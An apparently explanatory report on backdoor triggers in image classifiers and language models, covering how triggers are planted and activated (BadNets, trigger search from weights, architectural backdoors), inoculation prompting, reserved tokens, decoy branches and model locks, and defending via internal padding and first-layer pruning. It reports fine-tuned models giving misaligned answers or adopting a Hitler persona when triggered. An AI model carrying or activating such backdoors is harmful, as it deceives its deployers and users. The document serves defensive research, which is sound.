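# Keeping users from activating hidden triggers in deployed image models: fixed input formats and first-layer pruning

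## What is a hidden trigger, and how can a user activate it?

A backdoor makes an image model behave in a way it otherwise would not when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Training can create a backdoor, or a designer can build one into the network. The model performs as its owner expects on pictures without the trigger, so testing it on ordinary pictures does not reveal the backdoor. Anyone who knows the trigger and can submit a picture containing it can activate the behaviour. Some of the literature calls a backdoor a trojan, including *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme on the problem run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community.

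The usual example is a traffic-sign classifier whose trigger is a small square. When the square is in the picture, the classifier outputs the answer that the person who planted the backdoor chose, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Whether the operator can prevent this depends a good deal on where in the input the trigger sits, and therefore on how pictures enter the model.

### How a picture enters the model

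A model receives a picture as a block of H × W × C numbers, where H is the height, W is the width and C is the number of channels. Each input channel is one grid of H × W numbers. A grey picture has one channel, and a colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue. A colour picture 32 pixels high and 32 wide therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. C can be larger than three, since image data can also come from infrared and hyperspectral sensors, and a designer can add a fourth channel for any purpose.

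The first layer of the network turns this block into something the later layers can use. It does so with weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In a convolutional network the weights form small blocks, or filters, which slide across the picture. A filter covers a small window and extends through all the channels. At each position (i, j), filter k multiplies every number in its window by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

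$$a_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{u,v} w_{k,c,u,v}\; x_{i+u,\,j+v,\,c}$$

Here c indexes the channels, and u and v index the rows and columns of the window. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) attacked a traffic-sign network with 96 such filters in its first layer, each 7 × 7 pixels and three channels deep. Each filter therefore has 147 weights, and the 96 filters have 14,112 in total. A fourth channel would add 49 weights to each filter, and these would apply only to that channel.

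*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the other common design, the vision transformer. It cuts the picture into non-overlapping square patches of P × P pixels, writes out each patch as a list of P² · C numbers, where C is the number of channels, and multiplies that list by one trained matrix. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels and three channels, the list has 768 entries. With a fourth channel it would have 1,024, and the matrix would gain 256 rows that apply only to the new channel. Vision-language models, which take pictures and text together, can use the same step, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes.

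The first layer of a convolutional network or a vision transformer only multiplies and adds. Each input channel has its own weights and contributes a separate term to the sum. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, and a vision transformer applies the same matrix to every patch, so no first-layer weight is specific to one part of the image, such as the top left corner or the border.

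### A square on a traffic sign

Gu and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration of a hidden trigger. They used a dataset of 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the lower part of some of the stop signs, changed the labels of those pictures to "speed limit", and trained a network on the full set. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on pictures without the square was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on unaltered pictures.

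Although the average doesn't show it, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. An owner might have noticed this by comparing the network with an honestly trained one, but someone who buys a model usually doesn't have one to compare. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, so a user can activate a trigger without editing an image file.

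Wang, Yao and colleagues repeated the attack in *Neural Cleanse*, using pictures of German traffic signs with 43 classes and 32 × 32 pixels per picture. Their trigger was a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the bottom right corner, which covers 16 of the 1,024 pixels. The attacked model assigned 97.40% of pictures with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for a clean model.

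Wang and colleagues also wrote down a general form for trigger injection, the act of adding a trigger to an input at test time. With p for the pattern, it is

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot p$$

Here x is the original picture, x' is the picture with the trigger added, and p is a pattern the same size as x that contains the trigger's colours. The mask m sets how much of the pattern replaces the picture at each pixel, from 0 (the picture is unchanged) to 1 (the pattern replaces it completely). The dot means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For the white square, m is 1 on the 16 corner pixels and 0 everywhere else, and p is white on those 16. If a corner pixel has a red value of 0.30 on a scale where white is 1, its red value after injection is 0 × 0.30 + 1 × 1 = 1. A fainter trigger with m = 0.2 would brighten the pixel only slightly, to 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44.

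The formula does not cover every trigger, because p is fixed and some triggers change each pixel by an amount that depends on the picture. Reese and colleagues describe triggers that shift the colours of the whole picture, like a sepia filter, and other attacks bend the picture slightly.

If the link from the trigger to the network's answer depended on a few first-layer filters, an engineer could find and delete them. In a network for handwritten digits, where the trigger was a bright pixel or a small pattern always in the same corner, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger. They found none in the traffic-sign network, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. They suspected this was partly because the signs varied in size and angle, so the network would have to build its detector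 over several layers. A deployer therefore cannot count on finding a first-layer filter to delete when the trigger uses the same red, green and blue values as the rest of the picture.

A backdoor can also exist without any training on triggered pictures. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a network with a backdoor built into its design. A side branch takes the raw picture, amplifies very bright values with an exponential function, and adds the result to the internal signal near the end of the network. A 3 × 3 block of white pixels activates the backdoor. The branch bypasses the first convolutional layer, so deleting weights in that layer would not affect the branch.

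### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a model with a backdoor. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the behaviour the trigger was meant to cause. For a classifier f and a target answer t, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as probabilities over a set of test pictures, which in the notation used above are

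$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\,[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr\,[f(x') = t]$$

where y is the correct answer for x. An attacker wants both to be high. A defender wants the first high and the second low.

Even a classifier with no hidden trigger will mistake some pictures for the target class t, so a defence can't be expected to reduce the attack success rate to zero. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measures this baseline by training models on entirely clean labels and then showing them pictures containing the trigger. The rate was 0.001 for trucks with deer as the target, and 0.061 for dogs with cats as the target, since even a clean model confuses dogs with cats. If a defence brought the attack success rate down to 6%, that would be as low as could be expected for dogs and cats, but still well above the baseline for trucks and deer.

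If the test pictures include some from the target class, correct answers on those count as successful attacks. With ten classes of equal size, a perfect model without a backdoor would then have an attack success rate of 10%. Testing only on pictures from other classes avoids this.

An attack's success rate also depends on both the model and the trigger. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained 11,120 models with backdoors, varying the trigger's size, position and colour and the share of altered training pictures. Trigger size had more influence than the share of altered pictures. Architecture also matters, though neither of the two designs described above is immune. On the German traffic signs, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports a success rate of 75.0% for a convolutional network and 70.8% for a vision transformer, with clean accuracy close to that of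 the unaltered models.

### Trainer, deployer and user

The trainer produces the model's weights. The deployer obtains the model, runs it and decides how inputs reach it. The user submits pictures and gets answers.

Gu and colleagues consider only two parties, a user and a trainer. Their "user", whom this report calls the deployer, either hands the training to an outside firm or downloads a finished model, and accepts the model if it is accurate enough on a private set of test pictures. That check cannot reveal a backdoor, because the test pictures do not contain the trigger. The trainer can change the training data, the training procedure or the weights.

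The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by what they control. The capabilities it lists include control of the training data, the model, or the test data, and query access, which means submitting inputs and receiving predictions. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. Someone has to plant the backdoor during training and someone has to present the trigger later, but they need not be the same person. A trainer can share the trigger pattern with a user, who needs no other skill to activate the backdoor.

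This division of labour gives the deployer a chance to block the attack. The deployer may have had no influence on the training, but everything a user submits passes through the deployer's own code before it reaches the model's first layer. If the trigger never reaches that layer, the backdoor stays in the model but is not activated.

The argument holds only for a user who reaches the model through a service, such as a website or a programming interface. Someone who has the weights can run a private copy without the deployer's code and feed it any block of numbers. The weights also help a user find a trigger. While working on a defence, Wang and colleagues used the model's internals to search for the smallest m and p that would push clean pictures into a given class. Without being told the original trigger, they found patterns that succeeded more than 97.5% of the time. Some of these looked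 different from the original and appeared in a different part of the picture. An attacker with the weights could run the same search and then use the resulting patterns on the service.

### Ordinary pixels and separate entrances

The trigger pathway is the set of input positions or channels through which a trigger reaches the model. For the white square, the pathway is the red, green and blue values of 16 corner pixels. Users need those pixels for their own pictures. A deployer could paint over the corner of every photograph, but this would reduce accuracy somewhat if the corner contained anything of interest, and the network may also respond to the square in other places.

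Suppose the model takes four channels, three of which hold the photograph. The fourth was zero throughout training, except in pictures with the trigger, where it held a pattern. Ordinary photographs don't use this channel, so a user who fills it in is trying to activate the trigger. A border can also hold a trigger. For example, the model might expect a frame of fixed width around each photograph. The frame was black in normal training pictures, and a pattern in it is the trigger. In both cases, the trigger is in a part of the input separate from the photograph.

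The injection formula covers these cases with small changes. The mask of Wang and colleagues has a height and a width but no channels, so it applies equally to red, green and blue. To describe a trigger in the fourth channel, the mask needs a separate value for each channel, with 0 on the three colour channels and values above 0 only on the fourth. For the border, x must mean the whole input, including the frame.

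A trigger that uses only one colour channel can still overlap with ordinary image data. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes triggers that consist of a square in one of the three colour channels, and others that set the bottom row of pixels in one channel to a constant value. Every colour photograph uses these channels too, so a deployer who blanked out the green channel to stop such a trigger would also remove the green from every user's picture.

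A deployer loses little by closing an input pathway that ordinary pictures do not need. This is attractive because removing the backdoor from the model remains an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues conclude that existing methods can reduce the threat but cannot assure a defender that the model is clean. Retraining from scratch needs data and computing power that a deployer may not have. A narrower, more practical question is whether a deployer who knows or suspects where a trigger enters can close that pathway and leave the rest of the model as it is, either by filling the pathway with fixed values before the model runs (internal padding) or by removing the first-layer weights that read it (first-layer pruning).

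## Why would a deployer's own model contain a trigger?

Attackers planted the triggers described so far, but defenders also plant them to stop bad training data from shaping a model's ordinary behaviour, to draw an attacker's backdoor into a part of the network that can be thrown away, or to make a stolen model useless. A defender knows exactly what the planted trigger is and can often choose where in the input it goes, but the deployer still has to keep users from activating it.

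### Marking bad training data

Suppose a trainer buys a batch of road-sign photographs that covers weather and lighting no other source has, but many of the labels are wrong. Discarding the batch would lose useful pictures, but training on it as is would teach the model wrong labels. The trainer could instead add a mark to every photograph in the batch, train on everything, and leave the mark out when the model is deployed. If this works, the model repeats the batch's mistakes only when the mark is present. The mark is then a backdoor trigger, even though nobody meant any harm.

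Two 2025 papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, developed this idea for language models. Their mark is a plain sentence that asks for the unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. They then put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and left the sentence out at test time. The resulting model answered in English, but still often in capitals.

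This probably works because training changes a model's weights more when the model predicts an example badly. A model that has just read an instruction to speak Spanish already expects a Spanish answer, so training on that answer does little to change how the model behaves when nobody mentions Spanish. The instruction gives no hint of the capitals, so the model learns those as usual. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that drew out the bad behaviour most strongly before training also tended to suppress it best afterwards, with a correlation between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested.

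A small calculation shows how much depends on what the mark already means to the model. This is a derivation from a toy model, not a measurement. Let the probability of the unwanted behaviour be

$$p = \sigma(b + w\,m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where m is 1 if the mark is present and 0 if it is absent, b is the model's general inclination to the behaviour, and w is the effect of the mark. Start with b = −4, which gives a probability of 1.8% without the mark. Every training example carries the mark and shows the behaviour. Since m is always 1, each training step raises b and w by the same amount.

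If the model does not yet associate the mark with the behaviour, w starts at 0. For the model to show the behaviour on 98% of marked examples, b + w has to rise from −4 to 4, and half of that rise goes to b. So b ends at 0, and the model shows the behaviour half the time even without the mark. If it already associates the two, with w = 7, b + w starts at 3 and has to rise by only 1. Then b ends at −3.5, and the probability of the behaviour without the mark is 2.9%.

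Adding unmarked examples of correct behaviour also keeps b low, and it does so without pushing down w, so the rise has to come from w. A meaningless mark can then work as well as a meaningful one.

Two experiments by Tan and colleagues are consistent with this. Both used computer code with security holes, which is known to cause emergent misalignment. This is when a model fine-tuned on something narrow starts giving harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. In one experiment, they put an arbitrary string in front of every example, which did not prevent the misalignment. In the other, they put such a string into 6,000 examples of insecure code and left it out of 6,000 examples of secure code. That model gave misaligned answers only when the string was present.

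The variable m can be any feature that separates the bad examples from the good ones, not only a mark that someone added. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. A deployer's model can therefore contain a trigger that nobody planted. Closing an unused part of the input wouldn't help against this trigger, because fish are part of the ordinary content.

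### Which examples to mark

In practice a trainer has to sort the data before marking it, and will make mistakes. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of those mistakes. The researchers tested six combinations of a language model, a wanted trait and an unwanted trait, such as French and capital letters. Most training examples showed both traits and carried the inoculation prompt. A clean set, 5% of the data, showed only the wanted trait and carried a variety of other prompts. The researchers repeated the clean set until it filled a quarter of the training run.

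They scored the unwanted trait from 0 to 100 under prompts that did not ask for it. The average score was 22.4 with perfect sorting, 29.7 when 5% of the supposedly clean examples were bad, and 43.8 when 25% were. Marking clean examples as bad did little harm. The score was 20.9 when 25% of the marked examples were actually clean, so it is safer to mark a doubtful example than to leave it unmarked.

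### The behaviour returns with the mark

Inoculation changes when a model shows the behaviour but doesn't remove it. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write secure code" still brought out misaligned answers from a model they had inoculated against the effects of insecure code.

Later experiments measured the effect of restoring the original prompt. Gautam and Shah (2026), summarising *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), report fine-tuning three open models on dangerous advice about extreme sports, with an inoculation prompt. Misalignment was close to zero without the prompt and between 28.9% and 40.4% with it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. Averaged over five kinds of harmful advice, misalignment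 was 1.2% with no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and 48.1% with the prompt from training. Part of the 48.1% may come from the prompt itself, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which directly asks for bad behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues avoided this problem with a milder prompt. Their training data included 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, all asking for the answer in an unusual format. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the prompt, seven of the ten gave the name in at most 1% of replies. With it, the nine models where the inoculation had worked gave the name in close to 100% of replies, so the trigger produced the behaviour more reliably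 than ordinary fine-tuning had.

Other prompts also activated the Hitler persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced the persona up to 90% of the time in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced it at a substantial rate. To find what such prompts have in common, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal activations under each test prompt with its average activations on the marked training examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the similarity between these activations had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity of meaning between the prompts. A prompt seems to work as a trigger when it puts the model into an internal state similar to the one the marked examples produce, whatever the prompt's wording.

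More training can remove much of the effect. Gautam and Shah took about 200 answers that an inoculated model had given without the prompt, and trained the model to give the same answers with it. This reduced misalignment under the prompt by 96% to 100%. It also worked on many related prompts, although on two of the three datasets the bluntest "evil assistant" prompts still caused misalignment more often than the others. A deployer who can't retrain has to keep the prompt away from the model, which is hard when any user can type it.

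### Passwords and reserved tokens

A deployer can block a trigger more easily if users never need to write it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to tie the unwanted trait to a password, the rare letter string "dziew". In the bad examples, they added a clause to the inoculation prompt saying that the prompt applied only when "dziew" was present. The clean examples had wrong passwords or none, and some also included the inoculation prompt, so the model had to learn to tell the right password from others.

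At test time the researchers kept the inoculation prompt and varied the password. For capital letters, the correct password gave a score of 87.2 out of 100, and the best alternative gave 6.6. The lock was much weaker for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The correct password gave 75.1, the same password in square brackets gave 39.6, and no password gave 22.5. Across all six pairings, the correct password scored 35.5 to 80.5 points higher than the best alternative.

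Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest that a deployer could delete the password from unauthorised users' requests. The bracket result means the filter would have to catch variants of the password as well as the exact string. The scores without a password roughly indicate what would remain after filtering.

A reserved token is a stricter trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a trainer can add one that ordinary text never produces. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) used such a token to separate hazardous biology from the harmless biology around it. They placed it before hazardous sentences during further pre-training. They then fine-tuned the model on each hazardous question, once with a refusal and once with the token followed directly by the hazardous answer. The token is absent when the model is deployed.

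On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 79.2% to 17.9%. Average accuracy on tests of general biology, virology and non-technical subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training the model only to refuse lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology test further, to 1.9%, but cut the average on the other tests to 47.9%.

Lee and colleagues also tested what happens when a user types the token. The model refused 86.3% of hazardous questions without the token and 88.8% with it in the question, so typing it didn't help the user. This may be because the token came directly before the answer in fine-tuning, where a user can't write. When the deployed system had no entry for the token and split the typed characters into five ordinary pieces, refusals rose to 97.3%. All of this assumes that users don't have the weights.

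A new token means nothing to a model at first, and in the calculation the mark fails in that case. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to give the token a meaning in advance. Before fine-tuning a 120-billion-parameter model on risky advice, they trained it on about 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" context and behave well elsewhere. Outside the quarantine context, the fine-tuned model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model fine-tuned with the same system prompts but not trained on the documents.

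The result is modest, since an ordinary inoculation prompt reduced risky advice more and the benefit did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters. Some of the misalignment also returned without the token when prompts resembled those used in fine-tuning.

### The same idea in an image model

The closest thing to a reserved token in an image model is a fourth channel or a border that ordinary photographs don't use. The trainer with the badly labelled road signs could set the fourth channel to 0 for pictures from trusted sources and to 1 for pictures from the doubtful batch. If stop signs in the doubtful batch are labelled as speed-limit signs, the model can learn to answer "stop" when the channel is 0 and "speed limit" when it is 1. In service, the deployer wants the channel at its neutral value of 0, the value it had in training when the trigger was absent. A border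 could distinguish the two sources in the same way. This design is a hypothetical example to explain the defence, and none of the experiments in this section tested it.

Only some of the lessons from language models apply to an image classifier. It can't read an instruction, and a 1 in the fourth channel has no meaning to it before training, so the trainer can't rely on the mechanism that makes "You always speak in Spanish" work. Instead, the trusted pictures must include plenty of correctly labelled stop signs with the channel at 0. If the doubtful batch were the only source of stop signs, nothing in training would teach the model to treat them differently without the mark.

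The percentages don't carry over either, because they measure broad misbehaviour in text rather than a classifier's attack success rate.

One clear advantage of the image design is that a user who submits a three-channel photograph cannot write a near-copy of the mark into the fourth channel, which the deployer fills. In a language model, a prompt enters through the same text as every ordinary request, so a user can try endless variations on it. But given Kwon and colleagues' finding about internal states, a pattern in the colour channels might put the network into a state similar to the one the mark produces, and so act as an alternative trigger that closing the fourth channel does not stop.

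### Decoys for an attacker's backdoor

A defender who suspects that someone has tampered with some of the training pictures, but doesn't know which ones, can't mark them. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on training to separate them from the clean ones. The method adds a small side branch from the input straight to the final classifier, trains the whole network on the suspect data, then deletes the branch.

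The method works because a backdoor is easy to learn. Pictures with a trigger all share one simple pattern and one label, so a few layers are enough to connect the two, whereas telling cats from dogs takes a deeper network. Zhu and colleagues found that, in the first rounds of training, the side branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main network.

This head start is not enough by itself, since the main network would learn the backdoor as well in time. During training the prediction is a weighted average of the two branches:

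$$P(x) = w_o\,P_o(x) + w_h\,P_h(x), \qquad w_o = \frac{E_o}{E_o+E_h}, \quad w_h = \frac{E_h}{E_o+E_h}$$

Here o is the original network and h is the side branch, which the researchers call a honeypot. E is the entropy of a branch's prediction, which measures its uncertainty. If the side branch's prediction for a picture is confident (E = 0.1) and the original network's is uncertain (E = 1.9), the original network gets a weight of 0.95, so it can learn ordinary pictures that the side branch happened to learn first.

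Under the same rule, it would also learn the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues therefore added four terms to the training objective. These push the two branches towards different features and predictions, and keep the side branch close to what it has already learned. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the average success rate of five attacks was 90.79% without these terms and 0.48% with them.

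The success rate of Gu and colleagues' patch attack, with a trigger in 10% of the training pictures, fell from 99.93% to 0.00%, while clean accuracy fell only from 90.46% to 89.85%. The side branch still responded to the trigger every time at the end of training, so a deployer who forgot to delete the branch would be running a network with a working backdoor.

The decoy in this method is part of the network rather than a mark in the images. The attacker's trigger arrives through ordinary pixels, so filling an input channel with fixed values would not block it. The defender instead deletes the weights that hold the backdoor, which doesn't require knowing what the trigger looks like. Only someone who controls the training can arrange for the backdoor to sit in weights that are safe to delete.

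In an older method, the defender plants a literal backdoor to counter the attacker's. Wei and colleagues proposed it in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (2024), and Zhu and colleagues ran it on the same patch attack as a comparison. It reduced the attack success rate to 0.21%, but clean accuracy was 81.60%, about eight points below the decoy branch. Unlike the decoy branch, it also needed a trusted set, equal in size to 10% of the training data.

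### Locks, where the trigger has to stay on

In a locked model the trigger switches on the good behaviour. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ModelLock*, designed such a lock for companies that fine-tune an image model on private data and fear that someone will steal it. The owner picks a short text as the key, such as "with oil pastel", and an image generator redraws the training pictures accordingly. The edited picture is a blend,

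$$x' = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\,G(x, \text{key})$$

where G is the generator's version of the picture x and γ sets how much of it to mix in. This resembles the formula for trigger injection, with γ in place of the mask m, except that the pattern now depends on the picture.

The owner edits 95% of the training pictures and leaves their labels alone. The other 5% stay unedited and get a wrong label, which for classifiers is a meaningless extra class. The model learns to classify the edited pictures, which look like oil pastels, correctly and to put ordinary photographs in the extra class. Gao and colleagues report that average accuracy on unedited pictures across six datasets fell from 93.94% to 5.72%, while accuracy on edited pictures stayed close to normal. A thief who has the model but not the key (the generator and its settings) gets little use out of it, unless fine-tuning restores the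 lost accuracy.

This reverses the usual rule for a deployer, because customers send ordinary photographs and the deployer's system has to apply the key to each one before it reaches the model. With ModelLock, that means running an image generator on every request. A fixed key would take less computation. Gao and colleagues mention a similar scheme, FMLock, whose key is one fixed pattern of random noise added to every picture. In the fourth-channel construction, the key could be a constant pattern that the deployer's code writes into that channel.

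If the deployer filled the channel with its neutral value, every customer would get the locked model. So the deployer has to know which state of the trigger gives this group of users the behaviour they should have, and fix the pathway in that state. The trigger should be off for the badly labelled road signs and on for a stolen-model lock. Lee and colleagues' token could stay off for the public and on for vetted biologists.

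The difference also matters for first-layer pruning. Deleting a channel's weights has the same effect on the first layer as filling the channel with zeros. If the key is anything other than zeros, a deployer who prunes that channel and does nothing else removes the key and locks the model for everyone.

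## How does internal padding keep a trigger out?

With internal padding, the user supplies only the photograph, and the deployer's code writes a fixed value into the extra channel or border before the model runs.

Internal padding is a step in the deployer's code. In this field, "padding" also commonly means the rim of zeros that many convolutional layers add around their input so that the output keeps its size. That rim is part of the network and is there with or without a trigger.

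### Why the user's value has no effect

Split the model's input into x, the photograph, and r, whatever the trigger pathway holds. The model is then a function f(x, r). A user who controls both parts can put the trigger in r and activate the backdoor. The deployer instead gives users access only to

$$g(x) = f(x, v)$$

where v is the pathway's neutral value. (It has nothing to do with the column index v in the earlier filter formula.)

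Suppose two users submit the same photograph x, one with the trigger in the pathway and the other with the pathway blank. The service keeps only x from each submission and writes v into the pathway. The model then receives the same input, (x, v), in both cases, so it gives both users the same answer. If the model's answers are partly random, each answer has the same probability for both users.

This argument holds for every possible pattern because it doesn't depend on what the first user put in the pathway. It requires that the x the service copies does not depend on r, that v does not depend on anything the user sends, and that the model receives nothing else from the user.

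Internal padding overwrites everything in the pathway, so it keeps the trigger out even if the user knows the trigger, the neutral value or the model's weights. It also works when part of the network bypasses the first layer, as in the network with the side branch for bright pixels, because every part receives the padded input. A filter, such as the one for passwords in language models, must recognise the trigger and its near-copies, which is harder.

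The effect on the two standard measures follows directly. Clean accuracy stays the same, because the pathway of a clean picture already held v. For a trigger that lies wholly in the pathway, the attack success rate becomes

$$\Pr\,[f(x, v) = t]$$

where t is the target answer. This is the rate at which the model gives that answer with no trigger present. Suppose a model labels 980 of 1,000 stop signs "speed limit" when the trigger is on, and 12 when it is off. Padding would reduce the attack success rate from 98% to 1.2%, and the remaining 12 signs are ordinary mistakes.

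If a trigger lies partly in the pathway and partly in the photograph, padding removes only the part in the pathway. The proof can't be used to tell whether the part in the photograph is enough to activate the backdoor, so the deployer would have to test that.

### A fourth channel

For example, the classifier for badly labelled road signs takes 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers for each picture of 32 × 32 pixels. The user supplies 3,072 of them, for red, green and blue, and the service fills the other 1,024 with v.

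For example, suppose a filter covers one pixel, has weights 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 for the three colours and 5 for the fourth channel, and adds no constant. For a pixel with colour values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the colours contribute 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.18 = −0.04. A user who could write 1 into the fourth channel would raise the sum to 4.96. If internal padding sets that channel to v = 0, the sum for these colours is always −0.04.

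Some users will submit a file with four channels anyway, and the service can either reject it or reduce it to three. Rejection is simpler to check and leaves a record of the attempt, but it turns away people whose software saves a fourth channel by default. Reduction is safe as long as the service drops the fourth channel and doesn't blend it into the colours.

### A border

In the second case the model expects a canvas of 40 × 40 pixels, with the user's 32 × 32 picture in the middle and a frame 4 pixels wide around it. If z is the canvas and rows and columns count from 1, the service computes

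$$z_{i,j,c} = \begin{cases} x_{i-4,\;j-4,\;c} & \text{if } 5 \le i \le 36 \text{ and } 5 \le j \le 36 \\ v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The canvas has 1,600 positions. The picture takes up 1,024, and the system fills the other 576 with fixed values. With three channels, that is 1,728 fixed values out of 4,800. The picture goes in the same place every time, whereas the random padding in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) shifts a trigger that is already in the photograph.

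Filters near the edge of the picture read both the user's pixels and the frame. The proof still holds because every number they read is either part of x or equal to v. A vision transformer with patches of 4 × 4 pixels would cut the canvas into 100 patches, and the 36 around the outside would stay the same from one request to the next.

A user might submit a 40 × 40 picture that already has the trigger in its own frame. The service must not use this picture as the canvas, but it can reject it or keep only the middle 32 × 32 pixels. If it shrinks the whole picture to 32 × 32 instead, the user's frame ends up inside the photograph, where padding has no effect.

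The guarantee covers only the 576 positions, not the pattern itself. This limit matters more for a border than for a fourth channel, which has its own first-layer weights. The same filters process the border and the photograph, so a network that learned to detect a pattern in the border may also detect it a few pixels further in.

### Choosing the neutral value

The proof holds for any constant v. If v is badly chosen, users still can't reach the pathway, but the model may give bad answers to everyone.

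The usual cause of a wrong value is normalisation. Most image systems rescale each channel before the model sees it, using the mean and standard deviation of that channel in the training data:

$$\text{normalised value} = \frac{\text{raw value} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A raw zero therefore becomes (0 − mean) / standard deviation, which is usually not zero. Suppose the frame was mid-grey (0.5) in ordinary training pictures and black (0) in pictures with the trigger, and the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.25. After normalisation, the neutral frame is 0 and the trigger is −2. A deployer who adds a frame of zeros after normalisation happens to get the neutral value, but adding it before normalisation produces −2, which activates the backdoor on every request.

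In the road-sign example, the neutral value is a raw 0 and the trigger is a raw 1. If 10% of the training pictures came from the doubtful batch, the fourth channel has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so normalisation turns the neutral value into −0.33 and the trigger into 3. A zero written after normalisation corresponds to a raw value of 0.1, which no training picture had. It is much closer to the neutral value than to the trigger, so the network might well treat it as neutral, but training did not ensure this.

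In some models the neutral value isn't zero even before normalisation. *Alpha-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) adds a fourth channel to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, so that users can mark the part of a picture they care about. The channel is 1 for the foreground and 0 for the background. A user with nothing to mark should fill it with ones, since zeros would label the whole picture as background. Sun and colleagues sometimes trained the model on ordinary pictures with the channel set entirely to 1. With all ones, the model was right 73.37% of the time on a test with 919 classes, compared with 73.48% for the original CLIP. Alpha-CLIP has no backdoor, but the result suggests that a constant fourth channel can leave accuracy almost unchanged if the network saw the same constant in training.

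In *OceanTensorCube and ST-MMT*, Kim, Jang and Jo (2026) tested how setting input channels to zero affects a model that forecasts when farmed seaweed off the Korean coast will lose its colour. The model's input is a grid with 32 channels of ocean, weather and satellite data. It normally detected 100% of the reported cases, but with nine channels set to zero it detected 88.6%. When they instead held the same nine channels constant over time, it still detected every case.

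The zeros are unfamiliar values, but they also destroy some information that frozen channels keep, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. The mistake is still realistic, since a faulty script had already put zeros in those nine channels, and in a tenth, in the data for the 2026 forecasts. It would also be easy to miss, because the model gave lower probabilities overall and false alarms fell slightly, from 3.5% to 3.1%. A deployer who tests a candidate for v on labelled pictures should therefore check each class separately.

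Zeros can become a trigger by accident. In Kim and colleagues' training data, all the bleaching happened in 2025 and none in 2024. If a channel had been missing, and therefore zero, in only one of those years, the network could have used the zeros to identify the year, and from the year the label. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues used values only for dates covered in both years and put zeros everywhere else.

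The proof also holds for a locked model, because the key the deployer writes into the pathway is a constant that users can't change.

### Where the padding has to run

An image service typically decodes the uploaded file, converts it to three channels, resizes and normalises it, and passes it to the model. The user can influence several of these steps by choosing which file to upload, so the deployer should write v last, directly into the block of numbers that the model receives. Resizing after padding could blend the frame with the photograph.

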